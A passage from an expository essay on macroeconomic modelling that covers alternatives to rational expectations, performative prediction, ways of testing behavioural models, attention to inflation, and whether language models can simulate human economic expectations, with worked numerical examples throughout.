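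The researchers tested a classifier designed for these biases on five standard datasets and an artificial one, with simulated manipulation. When all the simulated people were biased, it was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate than a classifier designed for rational people. When a fifth were rational and the rest biased, the advantage was 4 to 9 points. When all were rational, it did slightly worse on three datasets and slightly better on the other three. Because the researchers built the biases into the simulated people, these results show how much a lender could gain by accounting for such biases if applicants have them, but not whether real applicants do.

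### Modelling the crowd directly

All these models start with an individual and add up the responses, whereas performative prediction models the aggregate response directly, without explaining why people behave as they do. Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced this approach in 2020, and *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reviews it. Its central object is the distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that result when the decision-maker uses a model with parameters θ.

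The idea has roots in economics, where Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked in 1954 whether a public forecast can come true if people react to it. They showed that at least one forecast will come true if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast and both stay within the same fixed range. Muth's growers faced a problem of this kind, since they had to find the one price forecast that their own planting would confirm.

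Suppose a lender charges more interest when it expects more defaults, and the higher interest causes some of them:

actual default rate = 4 + 0.5 × predicted default rate

A prediction of 4 per cent leads to a rate of 6. If the lender retrains and predicts 6, the rate is 7. Each round halves the distance to 8 per cent, which is the stable prediction. If the 0.5 were 1.5, the predictions would run 4, 10, 19 and keep growing. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if D(θ) changes slowly enough with θ, compared with how sharply the decision-maker's loss rises as θ moves away from its best value. Their theorem needs a smoothly curved measure of loss, so it doesn't cover a lender whose loss is the number of wrong approvals and rejections. For that case, Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a limit on how fast the distribution changes does not guarantee a stable classifier,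 which is why they needed aggregate smoothness.

A stable prediction can also do harm. The lender that predicts an 8 per cent default rate is right every year, so it sees no reason in its data to change. But if it charged interest as though it expected no defaults, only 4 per cent of borrowers would default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, or fitting the population as it is, from steering, or changing the population so that the model makes smaller errors. A company with enough influence over its users can improve its predictions either way.

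Because the approach doesn't model individuals, it can't be wrong about their psychology, but it also has no theory of how they respond. The lender can therefore learn D(θ) for a new rule only by trying that rule or by assuming that it resembles rules already tried. This is the difficulty Lucas raised, and here the trials can harm real applicants. The basic theory also assumes that the same rule always produces the same data, so it can't account for people who learn or who remember older rules.

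The distribution of scores also doesn't show who bore the burden of raising them. Suppose two reliable applicants start at 600 and 610 and end at 610 and 620. Each may have gained 10 points, or one may have gained 20 while the other did nothing. Both cases produce the same data, but in the second, one person bore the whole burden. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some set of individual responses can reproduce almost any distribution map, as long as the responses do not change how many people are qualified. A lender who wants to know the burden on individuals therefore has to observe what particular people do, as the Kenyan experiment did.

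## How much of the rational-agent model should a replacement keep?

Gabaix changed how people in the model weigh the future and kept most of the standard model, while performative prediction does not model individuals at all. An economist who gives up the standard agent has to choose how much to keep between these two extremes. Many economists fear that if they stop assuming rationality, nothing will limit what they may assume instead.

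### The wilderness

Economists often express this fear by saying that leaving rational expectations leads into a "wilderness", a word they credit to Christopher Sims. As Moll points out, Sims (1980) used the word in *Macroeconomics and Reality* about a different subject, "disequilibrium economics", in which prices adjust slowly and some people cannot buy or sell as much as they want. A firm's decisions then depend on how much it manages to sell as well as on prices, so economists can no longer study them separately from the public's tastes.

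Sims also criticised rational expectations. Suppose a firm must hire one period ahead and changes in demand are unpredictable. A rational firm then always expects the same demand and hires the same number of people, so an economist can't learn from its hiring how it would respond if it expected demand to change.

Sargent applied the phrase to "irrational expectations and bounded rationality" in *Bounded Rationality in Macroeconomics*. Rational expectations require that each person chooses optimally and that people's beliefs about the economy are mutually consistent. An economist who drops the second requirement has to choose a replacement from many plausible candidates. Sargent (2008) added that beliefs can be wrong in infinitely many ways but right in only one. Ridolfi (2024), in *Behavioral Macroeconomics*, repeats a version of this line and credits it to Sims too.

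The worry is reasonable, since an economist who can choose any beliefs can explain any data. But the one correct belief is correct only if the economist's model is correct, and Sargent says such models are always wrong in some way. The standard model also leaves economists plenty of choices. Stiglitz (2018), in *Where modern macroeconomics went wrong*, notes that one influential version contains ten kinds of shock.

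### Repair or replace?

Stiglitz argues that the standard model starts from the wrong microfoundations. As chairman of President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers, he oversaw forecasts that used surveys of people's expectations rather than calculations of what rational people would expect. He also objects to reserving the word "microfounded" for models of optimising agents. If people really saved a constant fraction of their income, a model that assumed so would have a sound microfoundation. He doesn't think they do, but he considers the infinitely long-lived optimiser a simplification too, and not obviously a better one. He compares adding missing features to that optimiser one by one to Ptolemy's astronomy.

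Stiglitz still wants microfoundations, for the reason Lucas gave. Some of Stiglitz's evidence has since weakened. For example, later research has cut the original estimates of how strongly households responded to the 2008 tax rebates roughly in half.

Reis (2017), in *Is Something Really Wrong with Macroeconomics?*, replies that critics attack a caricature. Reis looked at the work of eight young macroeconomists whom the editors of a leading journal had recently picked to present their research around Europe. One had found that it is mostly young people who change their spending when interest rates change, often because they take out or refinance a mortgage. Another had studied how banks that hold government debt spread a debt crisis. None of the eight fitted the picture of a field that ignores data, banks and differences between households. Reis also denies that failing to predict the financial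 crisis discredits macroeconomics, and compares economists to doctors, whom nobody blames for not predicting the date of a heart attack (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist).

This is a good answer to the charge that macroeconomists all use one crude model. It doesn't settle whether they should keep rational expectations, because in Reis's summaries none of the eight set out to replace them. Reis says it would have been easy to argue that the field relies too much on rational expectations, since at least a couple of workable alternatives exist.

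Agent-based modellers go further than Stiglitz. They program many individual households and firms with simple rules, let them trade, and observe what happens to the whole economy. Most of these models do without rational expectations, optimisation and market clearing, the assumption that prices adjust until supply equals demand. Dilaver, Jump and Levine (2016), in *Agent-based Macroeconomics and Dynamic Stochastic General Equilibrium Models*, compare the pricing rules in three families of models:

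- In "Keynes meets Schumpeter", a firm changes its mark-up over cost in proportion to its market share. If its share grows from 10 to 11 per cent, a mark-up of 20 per cent becomes 22.
- In the CATS model, a firm that sold everything last period raises its price by a random percentage, and a firm with unsold goods lowers it.
- In Eurace, a model of the European economy, a firm estimates how sensitive its customers are to price and sets the most profitable price given that estimate. If it expects to lose 5 per cent of its sales for each 1 per cent rise in price, it charges 12.50 for something that costs 10.

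All three models produce booms and recessions without an economy-wide shock. The first also reproduces the spread of firm sizes and many features of US business cycles but, like standard models, does badly on total investment. Dilaver and colleagues found little explanation of how the modellers chose parameter values in the most detailed tests of the first two models, and they could hardly judge how well Eurace fits the data.

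The rules are also open to the Lucas critique. If the government announces a sales tax starting next month, a CATS firm does nothing until its goods stop selling. The firm's prices also leave some goods unsold, so the model combines the disequilibrium that Sims originally called a wilderness with the bounded rationality to which Sargent later applied the term.

### Why a price forecast needs the whole distribution of wealth

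Moll would keep optimisation and market clearing and drop only rational expectations about prices. Moll is writing about models in which households differ in income and wealth, and begins with the example of someone who wants to forecast interest rates before taking out a mortgage.

In a simple economy of this kind, firms borrow their capital from households, and the interest rate depends on productivity, hours worked and total household wealth. Suppose that households with more than $150,000 keep 98 per cent of their wealth for next year and all others keep 90 per cent. In one economy, every household has $100,000. In another, half have $180,000 and half have $20,000. Average wealth is the same, so if productivity and hours worked are too, the two economies have the same wages and interest rate today. But next year average wealth will be $90,000 in the first and $97,200 in the second, and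 their interest rates will differ.

Today's prices therefore aren't enough to forecast next year's. A variable has the Markov property if its present value tells a forecaster everything useful about its future. Prices lack this property, but the full distribution of wealth and income, together with productivity, has it:

prices = P(G, z)

where G is the distribution and z is productivity. Households don't care about G for its own sake, but those with rational expectations have to forecast it in order to forecast prices.

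If an economist sorts households into 100,000 groups by wealth and income, G is a list of 100,000 numbers. To forecast G, a household must know how likely the members of each group are to move to every other group, which takes a table of 10 billion numbers. Those numbers depend on how everyone else plans to save.

The household also needs a plan for each situation it might face. Economists find these plans by calculating V(own wealth, own income, G, z), the highest lifetime utility the household can expect in each situation. If they try ten values of each variable, four variables give 10,000 combinations and 20 give 100 billion billion. Including G brings the number of variables to 100,000 or more. The equation for V is called the master equation and nicknamed the "monster equation".

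The problem comes only from what households are supposed to forecast. Once they have made their choices, a computer can easily work out next year's distribution.

Many economists avoid the monster equation by studying small shocks around a normal state, where they can treat future prices as if they were certain. HANK models usually work this way. But the method can't describe an economy that sometimes falls into a crisis and stays there. Moll gives a simple example of such an economy:

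average change in X = X − X³

X tends towards 1 (normal) or −1 (a slump), and occasional large shocks move it from one to the other. At X = −0.5 the average change is −0.375, so the economy is sliding into the slump. The approximation −2 × (X − 1), which is accurate near the normal state, gives +3 at the same point and wrongly predicts a strong recovery.

Per Krusell and Anthony Smith proposed another shortcut in 1998, in which households forecast from a few summary figures such as average wealth. In their model, unlike in the example with two economies, average wealth was almost enough for an accurate forecast. Moll doubts that anyone predicts interest rates from the population's average wealth, and knows of no evidence that people do. Moll prefers a variant in which people forecast future prices from current ones.

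Krusell and Smith's result also exposes a gap in Moll's argument. A problem can be very hard to solve exactly even when a simple rule gets close to the answer, so the difficulty of the monster equation doesn't prove that people's forecasts are far from rational. Evidence for that has to come from surveys and experiments. The difficulty does show that assuming rational forecasts makes economists' work much harder, most of all on questions about financial crises.

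### Three criteria

To keep economists from getting lost in the wilderness, Moll proposes that any replacement for rational expectations about prices should meet three criteria:

- It should be tractable, which means that households in the model have a much simpler problem to solve than the master equation.
- It should fit the evidence on what people expect, including how much they disagree, and on how their expectations affect what they do.
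- Beliefs should respond to the economy in the model. Where conditions are stable and familiar, they should come close to how prices really behave. In unfamiliar conditions they may be further off, but they must still change when policy does.

The last criterion is a weaker form of Lucas and Prescott's demand that forecasters not keep making costly errors. Moll suggests measuring an error by how much it costs the person who makes it. A household that expects an interest rate of 2.1 per cent when it will be 2 per cent has no strong reason to improve its forecast.

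Cognitive discounting and diagnostic expectations, at least in their usual forms, do not make a model easier to solve. Both distort the rational forecast, the first by shrinking expected changes and the second by exaggerating the effect of news, so the economist still has to calculate that forecast first. Theories in which people make rational use of noisy information have the same problem. This matters little in the small linear models where Gabaix studied forward guidance, because the rational forecast is easy to find there.

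### Taking beliefs as given

All of Moll's preferred approaches use temporary equilibrium, in which today's markets clear and people do the best they can given their beliefs about the future, whatever those beliefs are. In Muth's crop market, growers who expect the normal price when good weather is coming will drive the price below normal. The market is in temporary equilibrium even though their forecast was wrong. Farhi and Werning's level-1 households, who expect no change in their incomes after an interest-rate cut, are also in a temporary equilibrium.

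A temporary equilibrium is easy to compute because beliefs don't have to match what happens next. Economists can take the beliefs from surveys, which helps with the second criterion. But ordinary surveys measure beliefs only under today's policy, so this approach fails the third criterion.

Christopher Roth and colleagues tried to solve this by asking people what they would expect under hypothetical policies. The method needs a new survey question for each policy, and the answers may be unreliable because people who are unsure tend to give probabilities too close to 50 per cent. The same people will seem to fear high inflation if a survey asks how likely inflation is to exceed 10 per cent, but seem to expect low inflation if it asks how likely inflation is to exceed zero.

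### Learning from past prices

Sargent suggested modelling people as econometricians, who have to estimate what people with rational expectations already know. Under least-squares learning, people fit a simple equation to past data and update it as new data arrive. In the simplest case they expect the average of all past prices:

new forecast = old forecast + (1/t) × (latest price − old forecast)

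where t is the number of prices seen so far. If they replaced 1/t with a fixed number, this would be adaptive expectations.

Suppose growers in Muth's market now respond more strongly to price than buyers do, with β = 2 and γ = 3. Ignoring the weather, the price's deviation from normal is then −1.5 times the deviation growers expected. In this example, growers start by expecting a price 4 above normal.

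| Season | Forecast if growers expect last season's price | Forecast if growers expect the average past price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −13.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 20.25 | 0.09 |

Growers who expect last season's price to repeat make larger errors every year. Those who use the average soon reach the rational forecast of zero without knowing how the market works. Economists have proved similar results for more complicated models, but only under strong assumptions and for people with unlimited time to learn.

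In an economy with many different households, learners would need G in their equation to reach the rational forecast, but a tractable version has to leave it out. They may then settle on the best forecasts their simple equation allows, which economists call a restricted perceptions equilibrium.

Under least-squares learning, beliefs respond to policy slowly, and only after prices have changed. Someone with 40 years of data gives the latest year a weight of one-fortieth. A central bank's promise about future interest rates has no effect on such a person until it changes the data. This may describe people who pay no attention to central banks, but it can't describe traders who change bond prices within minutes of an announcement.

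Learning can also stop too early. In what Sargent calls a self-confirming equilibrium, everyone is right about events they see often but may be wrong about rare ones. A government can then keep a mistaken model of the economy for years, because the policies it chooses never produce the data that would prove the model wrong. A model that fits past data well may therefore be bad at predicting the effects of a policy nobody has tried.

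### Learning without forecasts

In reinforcement learning, the method behind some programs that play Go better than people, a household doesn't need to forecast prices. It learns from experience how good each situation is for it:

new value = old value + α × (reward now + β × value of the next situation − old value)

Here α sets the speed of learning and β is the discount factor. Suppose a household values its present situation at 50, gets 3 units of satisfaction this year, and ends up in a situation it values at 60. If β is 0.95, its experience suggests that the first situation was worth 3 + 0.95 × 60 = 60. If α is 0.1, the household moves its estimate a tenth of the way there, from 50 to 51.

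Moll and others are studying whether this could describe how households deal with changing prices. The approach could be tractable because the household has to track only a few things, and the household would gradually stop making expensive mistakes. The approach is less promising on the other criteria. The household has no explicit beliefs that an economist could compare with surveys, and Moll suspects that it would end up behaving more rationally than real people. It would also learn slowly, whereas most people live through only a few financial crises. A household with no idea of how the economy works also can't make sense of an announcement.

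### Simple rules

Moll's last suggestion is that people choose among simple forecasting rules. Ridolfi reviews models by Paul De Grauwe and others in which some people expect output to return to normal and others expect it to stay where it was. People tend to switch to whichever rule has recently worked better. After a few good years, more of them expect good times to last, so they spend more and prolong the boom, until a bad shock reverses their expectations and spending.

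These models are easy to solve, and people in Hommes's laboratory markets switched between rules in much the same way as the models assume. Beliefs also respond to policy, because trusting the inflation target gives people better forecasts when the central bank reliably hits it. But the economist still decides which rules people can choose from, so much of the arbitrariness in modelling departures from rationality remains.

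De Grauwe inserts the forecasting rules into equations for demand and supply without deriving those equations from the choices of people who hold such beliefs. Moll warns that replacing the rational forecast in an equation derived for rational people can produce inconsistencies. It is safer to specify people's beliefs first and then work out what they would do, an approach Klaus Adam and Albert Marcet call internal rationality.

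Even so, different models sometimes lead to the same policy recommendation, and a central bank then has less need to know which model is right. De Grauwe and Yuemei Ji found that an inflation target close to zero can cause long periods of pessimism, and recommended a target of 3 to 4 per cent. Szabolcs Deak and colleagues compared four models, including one with rational expectations and one with Gabaix's agents, and also favoured 3 to 4 per cent, because it makes interest rates less likely to get stuck at zero.

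### One portable parameter

Matthew Rabin proposed another approach in 2013, which he called "portable extensions of existing models". He advised economists to add a psychological parameter to the standard model so that one value of the parameter gives back the standard model, and to define the parameter generally enough to use it unchanged in many settings.

Models of present bias, for example, include the standard saver as the case where β is 1. When β is lower, people give the present extra weight. Economists can estimate β and check whether it differs from 1. They can also test whether an estimate from one setting, such as how people spend unemployment benefits, predicts how they manage a mortgage. This restrains economists from inventing a new bias for every puzzle. The noisy-response model of people facing a classifier also reduces to the standard agent when the noise is zero.

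The evidence that such parameters are portable is mixed. Bordalo and colleagues found that forecasters overreacted to news about many variables but underreacted to news about others, so economists cannot measure a single overreaction factor θ once and use it everywhere.

Rabin's advice conflicts with Moll's when the parameter concerns beliefs about prices. A model that includes rational expectations as a special case, as Rabin asks, is at least as hard to solve as one that assumes them, so Moll's first criterion rules it out. The advice doesn't conflict when the parameter concerns motives, because an economist can add present bias to households that forecast prices with a simple rule without changing what β means. There is also little conflict in a market as simple as Muth's, where the rational forecast takes two lines of algebra.

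One compromise, suggested by Moll, is to combine simple models with known biases by distorting a simple forecast instead of the rational one. Suppose the interest rate is normally 2 per cent and is now 4. A household whose rule of thumb is that 80 per cent of any gap from the normal rate will remain next year would forecast 3.6 per cent. If it also discounts the remaining gap by a factor of 0.85, it forecasts 3.36 per cent.

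This is easy to compute, but it gives up most of what Rabin wanted. A household that believed 68 per cent of the gap would remain, with no discounting, would make the same forecast, because 0.8 × 0.85 is 0.68. Data on forecasts alone therefore can't separate the bias from the rule of thumb, which the economist also has to choose. Economists can estimate how far people depart from the rational forecast because the model determines that forecast.

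## How can a new model of behaviour be tested before it guides policy?

At least five theories can explain why people respond weakly to promises about distant interest rates, and they can't all be the main reason. Most of them have a parameter that economists can adjust until the response is the right size. Such a model could match the response even if people don't behave as it assumes, so the match is weak evidence for it. Facts that played no part in building the model are a better test. Gabaix's basic model, for example, explains the weak response to distant promises, which it was built to do, but not the strong response to government transfers.

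Drew Fudenberg, Annie Liang and their co-authors have developed three measures that make such tests more systematic: completeness, restrictiveness and transfer performance. They have mostly applied the measures to gambles and simple games, where data are plentiful.

### How much could any model predict?

Even a perfect theory makes errors if people in the same situation behave differently. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a model's error with the lowest error that any rule could achieve from the same information:

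completeness = (naive rule's error − model's error) ÷ (naive rule's error − lowest achievable error)

One test used data from a Swiss experiment in which 179 students said what guaranteed amount of money each of 50 lotteries was worth to them. A naive rule predicts that a lottery is worth its average payout. Predicting each answer from the average of other people's answers for the same lottery gave an estimate of the lowest achievable error.

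| Prediction rule | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (naive) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility, the standard agent's rule | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Average answer for each lottery | 65.58 | 100% |

Prospect theory removes 36.43 of the 38.23 points of error that the best possible rule could remove. Most of its remaining error comes from people responding differently to the same lottery. An economist would need to know more about each person to make much better predictions.

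The completeness score depends on the problems used in the test as well as the model. Fudenberg and colleagues also tested a version of level-k reasoning in which the population is a mixture of levels. It was about 67 per cent complete in two large sets of games, but 97 per cent complete in games where one action was clearly best against an opponent who chose at random. When people tried to imitate a series of coin flips, the best existing model was only 14 per cent complete. It captured people's tendency to switch too often between heads and tails, but missed most of the other patterns in their sequences.

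### How much else could the model have fitted?

A model can also be complete because it is flexible enough to fit almost anything. To check this, Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, invent data at random and see how closely the model can fit them:

restrictiveness = average of (model's smallest possible error ÷ naive rule's error) across the invented data sets

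Errors here are the distances between the predictions and the invented answers. A score of 0 means the model can fit all the invented data, and a score of 1 means it never does better than the naive rule.

Suppose an invented population values a 10 per cent chance of $100 at $30 and a 50 per cent chance of $100 at $40. The naive rule predicts $10 and $50, so its squared errors total 20² + 10² = 500. A standard agent whose utility is a power of money would value the first lottery at $30 only if he liked risk, and he would then value the second at $70. The best-fitting power lowers the total error only to 488, a ratio of 0.98. In prospect theory, people can overweight small chances and underweight larger ones, so the theory fits both values exactly and has a ratio of 0.

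Fudenberg and colleagues repeated this with 100 invented data sets for the 25 Swiss lotteries that involved only gains. They required only that each answer lie between the lottery's two prizes and that nobody value a lottery below one that was plainly worse.

| What the model lets vary | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to money and two features of probability distortion | 0.95 | 0.29 |
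| Two features of probability distortion | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Attitude to money and one feature of probability distortion | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Attitude to money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 |

The full version of prospect theory has a restrictiveness of 0.29, which means it removes 71 per cent of the naive rule's error even on invented data. The 95 per cent it removes on real data is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. The version in the second row is almost as accurate and rules out many more patterns of behaviour, so it is the better choice. Restrictiveness scores depend on how the economist invents the data, and small changes to the method moved the full version's score between 0.17 and 0.41.

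The mixture of reasoning levels did better on this test because it could not fit most invented patterns of play. But an even simpler model, in which everyone reasons one step ahead and sometimes makes mistakes, fitted the real games more closely and ruled out more of the invented patterns.

Models of policy can also be checked for whether evidence could prove them wrong. Cognitive discounting implies that people who expect 52 per cent of a change promised for four quarters ahead will expect 27 per cent of one promised for eight, and a survey could show that they don't. If the economist allowed a separate discount for every horizon, the model would fit any survey of average beliefs.

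Another way to remove the advantage of flexibility is to forbid any fitting to the new data. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, used parameter values from earlier research to predict the answers in the Swiss experiment. Prospect theory kept 66 per cent of the completeness it had when fitted to those answers. Expected utility kept 85 per cent, though its completeness was low even when fitted. A third theory, in which people give extra weight to disappointing results, kept only 3 per cent, so nearly all of its apparent success had come from fitting.

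### Does the model work somewhere new?

Policymakers usually need predictions for a place or a rule that has not yet produced any data. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, fit a model in setting A, use it to predict behaviour in setting B, and calculate

normalised transfer error = error in B of the model fitted to A ÷ smallest error of any method fitted to B itself

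A score of 1 means that the model predicts as well as it would if the economist already had data from B. Andrews and colleagues collected valuations of lotteries from 44 groups of people and compared economic models with two "black-box" predictors, flexible machine-learning methods with no economic assumptions built in. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

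When the methods were fitted and tested on the same group, both black boxes beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small, with prospect theory's error on average 1.06 times that of the random forest. The economic models did better when the methods were fitted on one group and tested on another. Leaving out the best and worst 5 per cent of cases, the normalised transfer error ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

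The black boxes did badly when the lotteries changed. In data from 30 countries where almost everyone faced the same 27 lotteries, all the methods transferred about equally well, which suggests that the problem was not that the black boxes had learned quirks of one group of people. Suppose a group values an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. A decision tree trained only on this lottery predicts $3 for every lottery. Expected utility fitted to the same answer predicts just under $11 for a lottery that pays $20 with a 10 per cent chance and $10 otherwise. If people say $11, the economic model is nearly right and the tree is $8 too low.

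A new policy often puts people in situations that are missing from the data, so it resembles a new lottery more than a new group of people. This favours models with some economic structure. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, cites similar evidence from conditional cash transfers, where economic models gave better policy recommendations in new settings than black boxes did. However, Andrews and colleagues assume in their error ranges that the new setting is drawn at random from the same pool as the old ones, and they acknowledge that a policy change is unlikely to meet this condition. An economist could instead collect many past reforms, fit the model to data from before each one and test it on what happened afterwards. For a rare policy such as forward guidance at the zero lower bound, there may be too few cases to do this.

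Economists can also look for a model's weak points. Liang describes work with Fudenberg in which they trained an algorithm to recognise games where one-step reasoning would predict badly. They then generated new games of that kind and paid people to play them. The one-step model predicted these games poorly, though it had done well on existing data. They also studied other games where machine learning had predicted better than the model, and found that players were avoiding risk. Once they added risk aversion, the model predicted the existing data as well as machine learning did and continued to do well on new games.

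### When policy changes the parameter

A model can pass all these tests on past data and still give misleading predictions if a new policy changes its parameters, a problem known as the Lucas critique. Attention to inflation is one of the best-documented examples of a parameter that changes with policy.

*Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2025) compares randomised information experiments from several countries and years. In these experiments, people forecast inflation, some of them are told a public fact such as the latest inflation rate, and then everyone forecasts again. Those who already know the fact have no reason to change their forecasts, so a large response suggests that people had not been paying attention.

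In 2018, when US inflation was close to 2 per cent, households that received no information gave second answers that were 0.85 points higher on average for each point that their first answers were higher. Among households that received information, the difference was only about 0.2 points. The informed households therefore gave their earlier belief a weight of about 0.2/0.85, or 24 per cent, and the new information 76 per cent. As inflation rose after 2020, households in the United States and the euro area responded much less to information. The response fell less when the information concerned the Federal Reserve's inflation target, so people seem to have learned more about inflation than about monetary policy.

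Firms also responded less to information where inflation was higher. Firms in New Zealand, where inflation was low, responded strongly, while information did not change the short-term expectations of firms in Uruguay, where inflation was about 8 per cent. The two countries differ in many other ways, but Italian firms surveyed every quarter for a decade also responded less as inflation rose. Weber and colleagues considered changes in uncertainty, trust and the persistence of inflation as explanations, but concluded that the results are best explained by people knowing more of the public information when inflation is high.

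Pfäuti (2023), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, estimates that attention to inflation doubles once inflation exceeds about 4 per cent. Korenok, Munro and Chen, whose work Weber and colleagues cite, found that Google searches for "inflation" start to rise with inflation once it reaches about the same level.

To see how a fixed attention parameter could mislead a central bank, suppose that

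inflation = expected inflation + supply shock − 0.3 × (unemployment − its normal rate)

new expectation = old expectation + attention × (inflation − old expectation)

Suppose attention is 0.2 when inflation is below 4 per cent and 0.4 when it is above. These values are made up, but the threshold and the doubling follow Pfäuti's estimates. The central bank has only experienced years of low inflation, so it has correctly measured attention at 0.2 and assumes it will stay there. Expected inflation starts at 2 per cent and unemployment at its normal rate. A supply shock then adds 3 percentage points to inflation in each of two years.

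| Year | Supply shock (points) | Inflation the bank predicts (%) | Actual inflation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.2 | 4.4 |

According to its model, the bank must raise unemployment 4 points above normal to bring inflation down to 2 per cent in year 3. If it does so, inflation will actually be 3.2 per cent, and getting to 2 per cent would take 8 points. The bank also overlooks a reason to act early, since keeping inflation below 4 per cent in the first year would have kept attention low.

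Disinflation then slows. With inflation at 3.2 per cent, people stop paying close attention, and their expectations fall only from 4.4 to 4.16 per cent. Expectations would have fallen to 3.92 per cent if attention had stayed at 0.4. The threshold also lengthens the last stretch of disinflation in Pfäuti's full model. Pfäuti attributes half of the supply-driven inflation that followed 2021 to the rise in attention that year.

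The bank could also overestimate the effect of an information campaign. Based on the 2018 experiments, it would expect a household that predicts 8 per cent inflation to lower its forecast to 5.7 after learning that the current rate is 5. But if the household already knew the rate, as many households do when inflation is high, its forecast would stay at 8.

One solution is to model attention as a choice. In the theory of Weber and colleagues, people look up official statistics when the benefit exceeds a fixed cost. High inflation may raise the benefit, because inflation is then more volatile, or lower the cost, because the news covers it more. The difference matters to a central bank because it can lower the cost by making statistics easier to find, even when inflation is stable. Such a model comes closer to meeting Moll's demand that beliefs respond to policy, although the cost of information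 could also change.

### Can language models stand in for people?

Researchers cannot observe how people respond to a policy that does not exist yet, so some now ask language models to answer as people would. *Simulating Macroeconomic Expectations using LLM Agents*, released in 2025, applies this method to expectations about the economy.

*Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) describes early work in which Horton ran classic behavioural economics experiments on language models. The models' choices showed altruism, a concern for fairness and a bias towards the status quo. In another early study it describes, however, GPT's choices about how to divide a budget were largely rational, which is a drawback for an economist who wants to simulate human mistakes. Today's models are much more capable, but a model that reasons better may be a worse stand-in for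 a bidder who doesn't see that bidding honestly is the best strategy.

Language models can also act as the agents in a whole simulated economy. *EconAgent* (2023) used them to reproduce some well-known macroeconomic regularities more plausibly than earlier simulations had. But according to the paper, its agents still needed to respond more realistically to subtle changes in policy, which is what a central bank would most want from them.

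*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures how much information a language model already contains about a particular kind of behaviour by estimating how many real observations an ordinary machine-learning method would need to predict it equally well. If the method needs data on 500 households, for example, the language model's information is equivalent to data on 500 households. In a long-running survey of US families, language models contained a good deal of information about some economic variables but much less about others. Economists therefore can't assume that a model that predicts one variable well will do the same for another.

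Training a language model on human behaviour seems to help it predict what people do. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents Chiron, a model that predicted individuals' behaviour up to 28.4 per cent better than leading general-purpose models did. When it simulated social science experiments, its errors in estimating effect sizes were 82 to 94 per cent smaller than theirs. The general-purpose models' errors were thus at least five times as large, which is a reason to check their estimates before using them for this purpose.

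A language model may also reproduce a famous experiment because the results were in its training data. In *Teaching to the Test*, Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in a different task, classifying text from Federal Reserve meeting minutes. Some models did worse on text that could not have been in their training data. Researchers can add to the problem by rewording their instructions until the simulated answers look right, which is another form of fitting. So reproducing published experiments doesn't show that a language model can predict how people will respond to a policy absent from its training data.

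The experiments on attention suggest a harder test. Researchers could take a language model whose training data end before 2021 and ask whether its simulated households respond less to news about inflation when inflation is 8 per cent than when it is 2 per cent. This test would not be entirely fair, because Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia found such a difference between Argentina and the United States in 2017, and the training data might include their finding. It would be safer to publish the simulated responses before a new policy takes effect, along with the predictions of an economic model and a forecast of no change, and then see which is closest to how households actually respond.
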